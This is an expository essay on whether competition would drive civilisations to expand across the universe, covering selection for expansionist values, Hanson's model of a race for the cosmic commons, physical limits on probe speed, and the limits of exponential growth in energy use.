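Assadi names three things that could stop competition from settling the future. A world government could forbid practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Separate powers could agree among themselves to do the same. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that groups could safely ignore their competitors. Assuming that competition would decide the outcome if all three were missing, Assadi derives a minimum for the probability that it will:

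P ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence advantage),

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. Someone who gives each safeguard an even chance of existing must therefore put the probability at 12.5 per cent or more. Being confident that competition will not decide requires being confident that at least one of the safeguards will exist.

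A defence advantage would do less to prevent expansion than the other two safeguards. It would let a group keep its territory and way of life, as the sea once did for the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, whom farmers could not reach. But it would not stop others from settling unclaimed stars. In the worked example, the 99 groups are perfectly safe and still end up with 9 per cent of the territory.

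A government or an agreement could stop expansion, but only for as long as it lasted. Assadi points out that a world government lasting a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time that Earth can support life. If even one of the groups that replaced it wanted to expand, expansion would start then.

### Which values would spread

So far the argument predicts only that expanders will hold most of the territory. The Grabby Values Selection Thesis adds that, other things being equal, the civilisations and groups with the most territory will tend to hold the values that most help expansion. For example, a group that values spreading for its own sake will probably settle more stars than a group that thinks it wrong to disturb untouched worlds.

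Selection would favour groups that expand almost by definition, but the strength of the effect is disputed. Selection could act inside one civilisation, between groups that started from the same planet. In Hanson's 1998 frontier model, for example, settlers at the leading edge come to value whatever keeps them there. Selection could also act between civilisations, if those with more expansionist values took more of the universe than the rest.

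Selection is likely to be stronger within a civilisation than between civilisations, because a civilisation's many groups could found colonies repeatedly, while the civilisation itself starts out only once. The speed of light would also limit a more expansionist civilisation's advantage over distant rivals. If a mildly interested civilisation could send probes at 99 per cent of light speed, a fanatical one could hardly go any faster.

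Selection inside a civilisation would take time, though, and a civilisation might fix its values before it had expanded very far. Assadi describes how advanced AI could make this possible. AI systems that took the important decisions and enforced the rules would not have to age or die, could store detailed instructions with error correction, and could go back to an earlier version of themselves if their goals drifted. One generation could then settle its civilisation's goals for all later generations, leaving only selection between civilisations.

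Whether a civilisation that fixed its values would expand depends on which values it chose. If it chose to stay at home and could enforce that choice everywhere, its groups would no longer differ in their readiness to expand, and its territory would level off. This is an exception to the selection argument, but only for that one civilisation.

### Why selection might have little to act on

The civilisations that expand most could also care about things other than expansion. The earliest version of this argument that Assadi knows of is Carl Shulman's, from 2012. Shulman imagined two civilisations that begin expanding from nearby stars at about the same time. One wants to fill space with people leading happy lives, and the other wants only to spread. The first can copy the second's strategy, expanding as fast as possible while there are stars left to claim, and then start creating happy lives.

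The first civilisation's probes would have to carry extra instructions about what to do in the end, but these would add very little to the large store of information that any such probe needs. Shulman suggested they might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. At that rate, a probe travelling ten billion light-years at close to light speed would arrive less than four days late. Random differences in routes and collisions with dust would affect its arrival time far more.

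This objection weakens the prediction about values, but it makes expansion more likely. If patient groups with very different aims would all expand first, selection can do little to favour some of them over others. Expansion would no longer depend on a rare group with an unusual desire to spread.

Shulman also argued that the reachable universe is too small for tiny advantages to build up. Nothing that leaves now can get farther than about 16.5 billion light-years. In endless space, by contrast, any difference in speed would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light-years, a probe that was slower by one part in a trillion would be a trillion light-years behind, and the faster civilisation would have surrounded the slower one.

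The number of rounds of selection over that distance depends on how the settlers travel. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct flights need only two or three rounds of copying. Settlers who crossed the Milky Way in hops of five light-years would need about 20,000 hops, so small differences between them would have many more chances to matter. Shulman's point is therefore strong for direct launches and weaker for a frontier that advances star by star.

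Expanders could come to dominate even with few rounds of selection. Those in the worked example needed seven rounds to gain a majority because they only doubled their territory in each. Even the slowest probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would take a group from one star to more than 100 million galaxies, so a single successful launch could give a tiny minority nearly everything. The limit on rounds therefore weakens the claim that selection would gradually reshape the settlers' values, but not the prediction of expansion.

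Shulman's last objection is that digital probes might copy themselves for billions of years with almost no change. Living things evolve because their offspring differ from them, partly because of errors in copying genes. Digital systems can compare several copies of the same instructions and correct the errors. If so, selection could choose only between the kinds of probe that existed at the start, and happiness-seeking settlers at the frontier would not slowly evolve into settlers who cared only about spreading. Accurate copying would also make expansion more reliable, because each colony would inherit the same urge to expand.

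### Values that cannot wait

Expanding first works only for aims that a group can put off, such as creating happy people. Avoiding harm often can't be put off, so a group that cared a great deal about preventing suffering would have to think about it during the expansion. It might want to know whether the minds running its probes could suffer, how to avoid a terrible war with whoever it met, and what would happen if somebody corrupted its instructions. It might also decide that the risks were too great and not expand at all.

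How much a group loses through such caution depends on who its rivals are. Suppose it spends 1,000 years on these questions before launching probes at nearly the speed of light. If its rival is a civilisation a billion light-years away, the delay moves the eventual border by only about 500 light-years. If its rival is a less cautious group living around the same star and aiming at the same galaxies, every probe arrives 1,000 years late and its target may already be taken. Selection against caution could therefore be severe within a civilisation even if it were negligible between civilisations. This is a good reason to expect some continued pressure on values, but it does not make expansion any less likely.

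In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) also doubts that patient agents would keep as much compassion as Shulman's argument suggests. He agrees that selection weakens once agents can reason about distant consequences, and that some altruists who plan far ahead could compete for power as well as anyone else. But he thinks much of today's altruism comes from emotions that competition might eliminate, and he expects altruists to remain a minority. Selfish people who expected to live for billions of years would have just as much reason to plan ahead.

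Tomasik adds that values can change a great deal with hardly any selection, as human values still do. If values drifted like that in the settlers' societies, those societies could come to differ in how much they wanted to expand, even if every probe had carried the same orders. The ones that drifted towards staying at home would stop founding colonies, and selection would again favour the rest as long as unclaimed territory remained. Tomasik also warns that theoretical arguments about the distant future are often flimsy, and this applies to the thesis as well as to the objections.

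## How a race for territory could use up the territory

A civilisation without rivals has hardly any reason to hurry. When several groups want the same unclaimed star, each has a reason to get there first, because the first to arrive can keep it. Each could use more of the resources it already holds to get there sooner, and if they all did, they might use up much of the matter and energy they were competing for.

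The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out how colonists would behave in a race for the cosmic commons, the unowned resources of space that are open to whoever takes them first.

### What colonists at the front would choose

In the model, self-replicating probes set up colonies at sites such as stars. Each colony chooses what kind of site to aim for, how long to grow before launching and how many probes to send. It also chooses the probes' speed, range and resistance to damage. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving and that colonies have different goals and are free to pursue them. He also assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty site, so it goes to the first probe that lands.

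The number of probes that one colony can expect to deliver to its next set of sites is

G = R(T − x/v) / [C(v, h) × A(x, v, h)],

where T is the time from one landing to the next, x the distance flown, v the speed and h the hardness of the probes. T − x/v is then the time the colony spends growing, and R is the stock of resources it has built up by the end of it, after paying for a launcher. C is the cost of each probe, and A is the number that must set out for one to survive. A colony with 1,000 units of resources that pays one unit per probe and loses 99 in every 100 has a G of 10.

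One might expect selection to favour the colonies with the highest G, but at the very front it does not. Suppose that every colony there had ten successors. A colony that left a little earlier, or sent faster probes, would have fewer successors, but they would be ahead of everyone else's and would become the new front. Others could then overtake them in the same way. This goes on until colonies have no growth left to trade for speed, so the strategy that survives at the front is the one that maximises

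x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

At that point G equals 1. A colony at the front leaves one successor on average, however rich it becomes, and the rest of its wealth goes into speed, protection and probes that never arrive.

If a probe runs the same risk in every light-year, protection that halves that risk raises its chance of surviving a dangerous trip from one in a trillion to one in a million. A colony would therefore be willing to use up to a million times as many resources to build the better-protected probe.

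Hanson also finds that colonists facing a constant risk per light-year would not launch until growth at home had begun to slow. Economic growth rates in the Solar System have risen over history, so he suggests that our descendants would not leave in earnest until those rates started to fall. If so, slowing growth at home would be weak evidence that a civilisation's territory would level off, since expansion might begin then.

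### How crowding changes behaviour

Accidents and small delays make some colonies fall behind the front, into regions where others have already taken many of the sites. The value of landing at distance r from the origin at time t then depends on the chance Q that the next site will still be free:

U(r, t) = max [G × Q × U(r + x, t + T)].

The colony picks the stay, distance, speed and hardness that maximise this product. As crowding increases, each generation stays longer before launching, cares less about catching up and accepts poorer kinds of site. If hardness is fixed, it sends more probes at lower speeds.

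Crowding also makes information valuable. If a fraction P of sites is occupied, the chance of landing at a free one is given by

(1 − Q)/Q = εP/(1 − P),

where ε is 1 for a probe that cannot tell a free site from an occupied one and 0 for a probe that never mistakes an occupied site for a free one. With nine sites in ten occupied, a probe choosing blindly has a 10 per cent chance of finding a free one. Cutting ε to 0.1 raises that to 53 per cent. Colonists would pay more for good telescopes and last-minute manoeuvring as free sites ran out.

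In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson's account of the same model for general readers, colonists who fall behind give up a moderate speed for a small chance of going much faster, because no safer choice can return them to the front. Those at the front live austerely, because using resources for comfort would slow them down.

### What the race leaves behind

Colonies in the race use only some of the resources they reach. A colony trying to catch up with the front will not wait for a resource that is slow to yield a return, so it uses whatever supports fast growth and moves on. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. Most starlight and gas could be left over.

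A second wave of more patient colonists might use what the first wave left behind, although at less than 79 per cent of its speed they would reach less than half its volume. In his 2008 account, Hanson adds that a few colonists might stay when the rest moved on. Even a tiny fraction could fill the abandoned region quickly by the standards of the race and defend it against latecomers.

Neither work estimates what share of the resources would be lost. The equations are compatible with losing a millionth of them or most of the galaxy's. Hanson has only modest confidence in the scenario. In 2008 he gave at least a 5 per cent chance that its assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants a million years from now. How much a race would consume depends on what racers could gain by using more resources.

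### The price of speed

The first thing they could buy is speed. Accelerating a probe of mass m to speed v takes an energy of

E = (γ − 1)mc², with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

and mc² is its rest energy, the energy released if all its mass turned into energy. Near the speed of light, γ rises steeply while the journey gets hardly any shorter. The launcher also has to accelerate the fuel that the probe will use to stop. The formula in Sandberg (2018), *Space races*, gives the launch mass for a perfect rocket that turns all its fuel into light. The last column below combines the two costs, as the mass that a civilisation would have to turn entirely into energy to deliver one kilogram over 1,000 light-years.

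| Speed, share of light speed | Journey in years | Launch energy per unit of rest energy | Launch mass per kilogram delivered | Mass turned into launch energy per kilogram delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,111 | 1.29 | 4.4 kg | 5.6 kg |
| 99% | 1,010 | 6.09 | 14 kg | 86 kg |
| 99.9% | 1,001 | 21.4 | 45 kg | 960 kg |
| 99.99% | 1,000.1 | 69.7 | 141 kg | 9,900 kg |

Going from 90 to 99 per cent of light speed shortens the trip by 101 years. Going on to 99.9 per cent saves only nine more years and takes eleven times the resources, and reaching 99.99 per cent saves less than another year for ten times as much again. A settler without rivals would probably stop at 90 or 99 per cent.

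A civilisation racing a rival might use more matter to travel faster. Suppose two groups leave together for the same star, about 1,000 light years away, and one travels at 99 per cent of light speed. If the other travels at 99.9 per cent, it arrives nine years earlier and keeps the star for as long as it lasts. The extra speed uses about 870 kilograms of matter for each kilogram delivered, but a star like the Sun has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms. The first group then has the same reason to travel at 99.99 per cent.

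The same reasoning holds for less efficient rockets, although they need much more energy to reach high speeds. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion rocket would need a launch mass of 1.3 billion tonnes to bring a 30-gram replicator to a stop from 99 per cent of light speed. Launching it would take about half an hour of the Sun's entire output, which is still little energy to spend on gaining a star.

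A group that leaves later can still reach a star first if it travels faster. At 99 per cent of light speed, it can leave up to 101 years after a rival travelling at 90 per cent and still be first to a star 1,000 light-years away. In Sandberg's example, one group spends 80 per cent of a solar system's resources on reaching a star 200 light-years away, and arrives in 240 years. A poorer group would take about 360 years if it flew straight there, but could arrive in 214 if it first settled nearby stars and used their resources for a faster launch. The richer group could prevent this by taking the nearby stars itself. Sandberg concludes that when groups start from the same place at the same time, the one with more resources wins unless the other surprises it.

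### Rivals who would rather not race

A simple contest shows how such a race can destroy wealth. Two groups each hold half a galaxy and compete for a second one. Each wins a share of it equal to its share of their combined spending. If one spends a and the other spends b, both measured in galaxies, the first ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

If both sides try to end up with as much as possible, each spends 0.25 of a galaxy. They still split the new galaxy evenly, as they would have if neither had spent anything. Each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy instead of 1, so the race has used up a quarter of what the two galaxies held.

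Both groups would do better to agree in advance on how to divide the second galaxy, so racing for it is a coordination failure. The agreement would be difficult to keep across light-years, but both sides would want it kept.

Some rivals would not want the agreement. In *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), the research organisation Forethought calls value systems "locusts" if their only aim is to acquire and consume resources. Shulman's civilisation that cares only about spreading is an example. Unlike a group that wants to create happy people or paperclips, locusts don't need any resources left at the end. They would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and offering them a share of the resources saved by an agreement wouldn't persuade them, because they don't value those savings.

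In the contest above, a locust would spend its whole half-galaxy. The other group's best reply is to spend about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it 29 per cent of the new galaxy and leaves the locust with 71 per cent. The locust then starts the next round with more to spend than its rival. Patient groups cannot do here what Shulman argues they can, which is to copy pure expanders and pursue their own aims later, because copying a locust destroys the resources those aims require.

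Locusts would still have to build spacecraft, solve new problems and outwit rivals, which probably takes a great deal of intelligence. Whether their lives would contain anything worth having, such as joy or friendship, depends on how closely those things are tied to being good at competing, which nobody knows.

Locusts could also appear in a civilisation that started with none, since a long enough race could select for them. One remedy is to stop such groups from forming or growing strong, for example through the rules against racing that Forethought proposes, but the degree of control this requires could go badly wrong in other ways.

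All of this depends on extra spending continuing to win extra territory. If spending more than a thousandth of a galaxy brought no further advantage, each side would spend a thousandth and take half of the new galaxy, and the locust would do no better than its rival. The amount wasted and the danger from locusts therefore depend on whether extra spending stops helping at some point, and how low that point is.

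### Dust, gas and the limits on speed

For speed, there does seem to be a ceiling. Sandberg estimates it by asking when the impact of a single dust grain would carry enough energy to break every chemical bond in the probe:

γ_max = 1 + km / (m_d c²),

where m is the mass of the probe, m_d the mass of the grain and k the energy that holds a kilogram of the probe together, about 66 million joules for diamond. With a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram, a one-kilogram probe could not safely exceed 63 per cent of light speed. A one-tonne probe could go faster than 99.999 per cent. Dust therefore gives racers a reason to build heavier probes, which cost more.

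The thin gas between the stars is harder to avoid, because at these speeds it strikes the probe like a beam of radiation. At 94 per cent of light speed, it delivers about 150 kilowatts to each square metre of the probe's front. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at 99.7 per cent of light speed, where γ is about 12. A long cylinder with a front of one square centimetre could reach a γ of 96. Even at that speed, a perfect rocket would need to convert only about 18 tonnes of matter into energy for each kilogram it delivered. Unless racers find materials tougher than anything made of molecules, speeding up a handful of probes cannot use up a noticeable part of a star.

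A race could use up the territory if the racers launched enormous numbers of probes. As in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the number of probes needed for one to arrive grows exponentially with the distance travelled through dust, and Sandberg describes the effect as nearly all-or-nothing. Suppose a probe hits a dust grain that destroys it once every 1,000 light-years on average. About 150 probes must then be launched for one to travel 5,000 light-years, and almost 500 million for one to travel 20,000. Racers could avoid most of that loss by making the longer trip in four stages, but each stop adds a round of selection.

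Dust therefore matters to the dispute between Hanson and his critics. In his 2008 account, Hanson assumes that no probe can cover a million light-years reliably and quickly in a single voyage, so settlers must stop often to rebuild. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct flights make no such stops. Which account is right may depend on location, since dust is much thicker inside galaxies. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2014 interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg says that dust is thick enough to block light in some directions within the plane of the Milky Way. Hanson's race is therefore more plausible inside a galaxy than between galaxies.

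### How fast a star can burn

Sandberg does not find that large-scale settlement would waste significant resources. He calculates that the mass of one solar system, converted perfectly, would be enough to send 540 billion tonnes of probes at 96 per cent of light speed to each of 10¹⁵ stars. But he makes an exception for rivals who have all reached the speed limit, because each extra probe then gives a group another chance to get through first. If every extra probe keeps improving the odds, the rivals are back in the contest where each uses up half of what it has.

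Colonies could use only a small fraction of a star's energy during the race, because stars release their light slowly. If a colony spent 1,000 years of its star's whole output on launches, it would use about a ten-millionth of the light that a star like the Sun gives off in its lifetime. Even if every star in the Milky Way were devoted to the race for the 100,000 years that light takes to cross the galaxy, the loss would be about one part in 100,000.

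To lose much more than that, racers would need a way to convert the star's matter into energy quickly, perhaps by feeding it to a black hole. Nobody knows how feasible it would be to harvest most of a star's energy quickly, so Forethought calls the likely size of the waste "pretty unclear". In the worst case, it thinks, racing could consume much of what the future could have been worth. Hanson expects racers to use rock and metal that machines can work easily first, so these are at greater risk than starlight.

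### Whether the winner can keep the prize

The last limit is secure ownership. If the first settlers at a star can hold it, devoting more resources to that star is pointless once they have arrived. Hanson judged in 2008 that conquering even a moderately developed site would take far more resources than the site was worth. Sandberg's model assumes that ownership is secure, because owners could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, leaving an invader with a net loss. The threat of destruction would not deter a locust that enjoyed it, or an attacker that wanted the owners gone more than it wanted their star.

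If settlers could not hold what they had claimed, they would keep spending resources on an arms race. One rough estimate of the damage from unrestrained locusts assumes that they take nearly everything if attackers have the advantage and almost nothing if defenders do. On that assumption, someone who puts the chance of a defence advantage at 80 per cent might expect to lose about 20 per cent of the value of the future.

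A defence advantage does not protect stars that nobody holds yet. In Hanson's model, colonists burn their resources even though the first to land at a site always keeps it. Secure ownership could also make rivals willing to use more resources before anyone arrives, because a site is worth more if the winner keeps it permanently.

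## Why growth must slow, and why a civilisation might level off

Growth has limits even without competition. If energy demand kept growing at its average rate over the past 75 years, about 2.4 per cent a year, it would exceed every known source within a few thousand years, so growth must slow. It is less clear whether growth must also stop, and the answer may differ for energy and territory.

### How long exponential growth can last

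Energy use that grows 2.3 per cent a year doubles about every 30 years. At that rate, humanity's energy use would rise from today's level to the Sun's whole output in 44 doublings, or about 1,300 years.

Bigger sources of energy would not help for long. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg says that matter spiralling into a rapidly spinning black hole could give up almost 40 per cent of its mass as energy. If a civilisation could feed the whole Sun into such a black hole, growth at 2.3 per cent a year would use up the energy in about 2,400 years. After 3,400 years, the same growth would require the starlight of all 20 billion reachable galaxies. By then, a ship travelling at almost the speed of light would have covered about a thousandth of the distance to the Andromeda galaxy.

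Settling other stars supplies more energy, but only as fast as ships can get there. A civilisation that expands from one star in every direction at a constant speed fills a sphere, whose volume V grows with the cube of the time t since it set out. Its yearly growth, as a share of what it already holds, is

(dV/dt) / V = 3/t.

The growth rate, 3/t, is 3 per cent a year after 100 years, 0.3 per cent after 1,000 and 0.03 per cent after 10,000. It does not depend on the speed of the ships, so even travel at light speed would give a civilisation a larger sphere but no higher rate of growth. In the Milky Way the rate would fall further, because the galaxy's disc is only about 1,000 light-years thick. A civilisation wider than that could spread only sideways, and its growth rate would be 2/t.

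Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, work out when steady growth would meet each physical limit in turn. The time to a limit is

t = k/r,

where r is the yearly growth rate and k measures how far away the limit is on a logarithmic scale. A limit that is a thousand times larger adds only about 7 to k. The table gives their results for growth of 1 and 15 per cent, and applies their formula to 2.3 per cent.

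| Limit | k | Years at 1% | Years at 2.3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 9.1 | 910 | 400 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings Earth to the boiling point of water | 10 | 1,000 | 430 | 67 |
| The oceans run out of deuterium | 19–22 | 1,930 | 880 | 147 |
| The Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 3,060 | 1,330 | 204 |
| New stars would have to come faster than light allows | 36–44 | 4,360 | 1,790 | 237 |

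Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, is a fuel for nuclear fusion. The oceans hold enough to supply today's energy use for 25 billion years, but if energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, the deuterium would run out in under 900 years. The last row assumes a civilisation that uses all the light of every star it holds. If its energy use kept growing by 2.3 per cent a year, its frontier would have to move at light speed once it was 130 light-years from home.

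The 15 per cent column comes from the recent growth in electricity use by data centres, which Nachtrieb and Smith attribute to AI. Their simple estimate applies this rate to all the energy humanity uses, although by their figures AI used only 1.5 per cent of electricity in 2024. Growing at 15 per cent a year, AI would take at least 28 years to use as much energy as humanity uses today, so the dates in that column are at least 28 years too early.

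Nachtrieb and Smith also ran a simulation in which AI's demand grows by 15 per cent a year and all other demand by 2 per cent. Solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100, and the deuterium runs out in about 2200. By their own formula, however, the planet would reach boiling point long before 2200, so that date could hold only if most of the fusion took place in space. Both dates also need 15 per cent growth to last for generations. Nachtrieb and Smith note that the price of electricity, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training data, among other things, could slow it, so the order of the limits is much more reliable than the dates.

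### The heat limit on a planet

Boiling is a lenient test, since a planet would become hard to live on well before that. *Waste Heat and Habitability* calculates the warming from an energy balance. A planet's surface must give off as much heat as it takes in from its star and from the machines on it:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴.

Here S is the sunlight arriving above the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre for Earth, and A is the share reflected, about 0.3. Q is the waste heat per square metre, T the surface temperature, σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and τ a number that describes how easily heat escapes through the atmosphere. If T₀ is the temperature without waste heat, the warming ΔT is

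ΔT = T₀ × ([1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A))]^¼ − 1).

Waste heat from human energy use, now 0.04 watts per square metre, warms Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. That is tiny compared with the warming from greenhouse gases, but giving up fossil fuels would not remove it.

*Waste Heat and Habitability* uses two warming thresholds. A rapid rise of 6 degrees might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide. With a rise of about 42 degrees, enough water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere for the planet to lose its oceans to space. By the formula above, the thresholds correspond to about 20 and 170 watts per square metre. If energy use grew by 1 per cent a year from today's level, Earth would reach them in roughly 630 and 840 years. At 2.4 per cent a year, it would reach them in about 260 and 350 years.

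The thresholds imply a ceiling of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ watts for a planet like Earth, or roughly K1. The paper gives a lower ceiling, K 0.85 to 0.9, but its own formula does not produce that figure.

Better technology would not delay overheating for long. If machines gave off a tenth as much heat for the same energy, growth at 2.4 per cent would cancel the gain within a century. Solar power helps more, because the sunlight would have warmed the planet anyway, but panels reflect less light than the ground they cover. Perfectly black panels would add heat equal to about 30 per cent of the power they collect. Covering the whole Earth with them would warm it by about 27 degrees and leave no more sunlight to collect.

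A civilisation could also shade its planet, for example with reflective particles in the air or screens in space. That would leave it with less solar power, though it could make up the difference with fusion.

Beyond that, a growing civilisation can ruin its planet, stop increasing its energy use there, or move its industry into space. Structures in orbit can spread over a far larger area than a planet's surface, and the heat they radiate doesn't warm the planet. With present technology, making another planet habitable might take up to 100,000 years, and chemical rockets would need about as long to reach the nearest stars. The heat limit is only centuries away, so growth would have to move into orbit around the Sun first.

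The waste-heat argument is strong because it rests on well-tested physics and depends only weakly on the exact numbers. But it applies only to energy use on a planet's surface, so a civilisation that wants to keep growing has a reason to leave the planet.

### The sustainability solution

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, extend the idea of a limit from one planet to the galaxy. They propose that nobody seems to have come here because intelligent civilisations cannot sustain exponential or other fast growth. Those that grew fast would have collapsed, perhaps even after settling the galaxy, and the survivors would have grown too slowly to reach us.

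Earth's supply of matter and sunlight is at best constant, so consumption cannot keep growing for ever. Examples used to support this argument include societies that ran down their resources and shrank, such as Easter Island's, and others that managed theirs well for a long time. They also include human populations that never expanded exponentially, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, who are no less intelligent for it.

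This is a reasonable warning against assuming that every civilisation grows like industrial society. It is weaker as an explanation of why nobody has filled the galaxy, because that does not take exponential growth. Haqq-Misra and Baum are answering Michael Hart, whom they quote as describing a frontier that moves outwards at a steady tenth of light speed and crosses most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Territory that expands like this grows with the cube of time at most, so near the end of that period it would be growing by less than 0.001 per cent a year.

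Haqq-Misra and Baum's phrase "other faster-growth" covers this case, but their evidence does not, because it comes from societies that collapsed when they used up a fixed stock of soil, forest or game. Reaching new stars adds to the stock, and settlers who used each star's resources slowly could expand indefinitely without depleting any of them.

Haqq-Misra and Baum concede that the limits to exponential growth may lie beyond a single planet, perhaps at the scale of a solar system, and that such growth might even be sustainable. They also say that humanity could still colonise the galaxy if it switched to slower growth. Their proposal therefore gives a reason to expect an end to rapid growth in energy use, but not an end to expansion.

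### From cities to burnout

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, offer a mechanism that would stop civilisations before they reached the stars. They start from a 2007 study of cities by Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that many urban quantities follow

Y = Y₀N^β,

where N is a city's population, Y is a quantity such as wages or crime, Y₀ is a constant and β shows how fast Y rises with population. If β is 1, a city twice as large has twice as much. Bettencourt and colleagues found values of around 1.2 for economic output, patents, wages, crime and disease. At that value, a city twice as large has 2.3 times as much, or 15 per cent more per person. They put this down to social contact, since people in larger cities deal with more people. Wong and Bartlett say that total energy use also rises faster than population.

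The next step is an equation for how a city grows. Suppose that it spends what it produces on keeping its people alive and on adding new ones:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N,

where R is the cost of maintaining one person and E the cost of adding one. If β is below 1, upkeep eventually absorbs everything and the population levels off. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1, the growth rate itself rises as the city grows, and the population becomes infinite at a definite date. Without upkeep, that date is

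T = 1 / [(β − 1)g],

where g is the growth rate at the start. A city growing at 2 per cent a year with β at 1.2 would get there in 250 years. Exponential growth at 2 per cent over the same period would multiply its population only about 140 times.

No real city can become infinite, so it would run out of resources and shrink unless something changed. Bettencourt and colleagues suggested that a major innovation can change the constants in the equation, which puts the city on a new curve and delays the crisis. But each new curve starts from a larger population, so the next crisis comes after a shorter time. The time between innovations is roughly proportional to 1/N^(β − 1), so with β at 1.2 it halves each time the population grows 32-fold.

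Wong and Bartlett then apply this to a whole planet. They conjecture that a world connected by the internet, where people can deal with each other wherever they live, behaves like one enormous city, with β above 1. It would have to innovate faster and faster, until the time available for the next innovation was shorter than the time needed to produce it. One missed innovation, or a shock such as a war or a climate disaster at a bad moment, would then bring collapse. Wong and Bartlett call this "asymptotic burnout".

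They think a civilisation that meets every deadline could in principle keep going for ever if β is below 2. That is true if the population rises by a fixed number between one innovation and the next. If it rises by a fixed proportion, which is the more natural assumption, the intervals shrink so quickly that their total is finite for any β above 1, and in their model the civilisation could not keep going for ever.

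The alternative to burnout is a "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation gives up unbounded growth in favour of stability and well-being. To do this, it has to understand the danger and learn how to change course before it collapses. Wong and Bartlett offer some small precedents: the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, the cut in nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to fewer than 14,000, the 1982 moratorium on whaling, and Bhutan, whose government aims to maximise "Gross National Happiness". People can stop a particular harmful practice, as these cases show, but in none of them did a whole society end its growth, and Wong and Bartlett themselves doubt how much Bhutan proves.

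They conclude that either way, a civilisation stops growing before it spreads through the galaxy. A civilisation that awakened would have a reason to hold its population and energy use steady at home, but it could still send out a few self-replicating probes.

### Whether planets grow like cities

The weakest step comes earlier, in the use of the city data. Bettencourt and colleagues compared many cities at one date, but Wong and Bartlett need to know what happens to a single system as it grows.

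Suppose a town of 100,000 people covers 100 square kilometres and a city of a million covers 500. Comparing them gives an exponent β of 0.7 for land, even if each adds land in proportion to its new residents and so never becomes denser. In that case, the exponent would reflect only that the city was built more densely, not that places become denser as they grow.

Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, find this pattern in real data. Comparing 19 cities at a single date gave a β for land between 0.5 and 0.7, although each city's area grew roughly in line with its population. They also followed wages in 363 American urban areas from 1969 to 2015. Comparing the areas in 2006 gave a β of 1.13, close to what theories of social contact predict, while following each area over time gave values that varied widely and averaged between 4 and 5. Population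 growth alone is unlikely to raise wages so steeply, since pay also rises over time for other reasons, but 1.13 still did not describe how the areas grew.

Marquis and Barthelemy show that the two kinds of exponent agree only under restrictive conditions, roughly when large cities are scaled-up versions of small ones with similar histories. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) reports that they differ for economic output, household electricity use and road length in Chinese cities.

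The claim about energy is shaky even for comparisons between cities. According to *A synergetic perspective on urban scaling, urban regulatory focus and their interrelations*, Bettencourt and colleagues put household electricity among the needs that rise in proportion to population, with β near 1. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013) finds that most urban measures rise this way, however one draws the city's boundary. *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024), a review, notes that the choice of boundary can move some measures from one scaling class to another. If β for energy is 1 or less, demand never becomes infinite.

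If the world had become one city with β above 1, its population should be growing faster as it becomes larger and better connected. Population growth is slowing instead, as Haqq-Misra and Baum note. Energy demand grew by 1.3 per cent in 2025, well below its 75-year average growth rate. Wong and Bartlett suggest that exchanges between artificial agents could push β higher in future, but nobody can check this yet. They also say there is no evidence so far for their hypothesis beyond its basis in the patterns of life on Earth. The arithmetic of ordinary exponential growth gives a better reason to expect a slowdown, and it doesn't depend on a theory of cities.

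### How little a civilisation might need

A civilisation might also level off because it has no use for more. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, suggests that technology everywhere reaches a plateau somewhat above ours and far below K2. He calls such technology "mundane", meaning better versions of what we have but nothing as transformative as electricity was. As signs that progress may be slowing, he mentions the slower improvement of computer chips and a study finding that papers and patents have become less disruptive.

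He adds that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979, so a civilisation with a stable population may have little reason to build a Dyson swarm. The fall is decent evidence that wealthy people do not always want more energy each year, but much weaker evidence for a ceiling on technology. A few slow decades are a poor guide to what engineers could do in 10,000 years, and Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for a swarm needs self-copying machines but no new physics.

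A ceiling on energy use would not by itself stop a civilisation from exploring other stars. Corbet accepts that even near-future technology might reach the nearest ones, and he proposes that civilisations stop exploring out of boredom and fear. In his account, each new civilisation that probes discover is less interesting than the last, while the danger that the probes will turn on their makers remains. In his example, the galaxy holds 100,000 civilisations, probes spread at a thousandth of the speed of light, and interest runs out after 100 encounters. Exploration then ends after about 1.9 million years, some 1,800 light-years from home.

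Corbet thinks the weakest part of his explanation may be its requirement that every civilisation either has enough neighbours to lose interest in exploring or doesn't want to send self-replicating probes. He says that if civilisations are rare, they would still want to explore large volumes of space. So his explanation fails where civilisations are rare, which is also where expansion is easiest. It also counts only the knowledge that probes send home, not what settlers would gain from having their own star.

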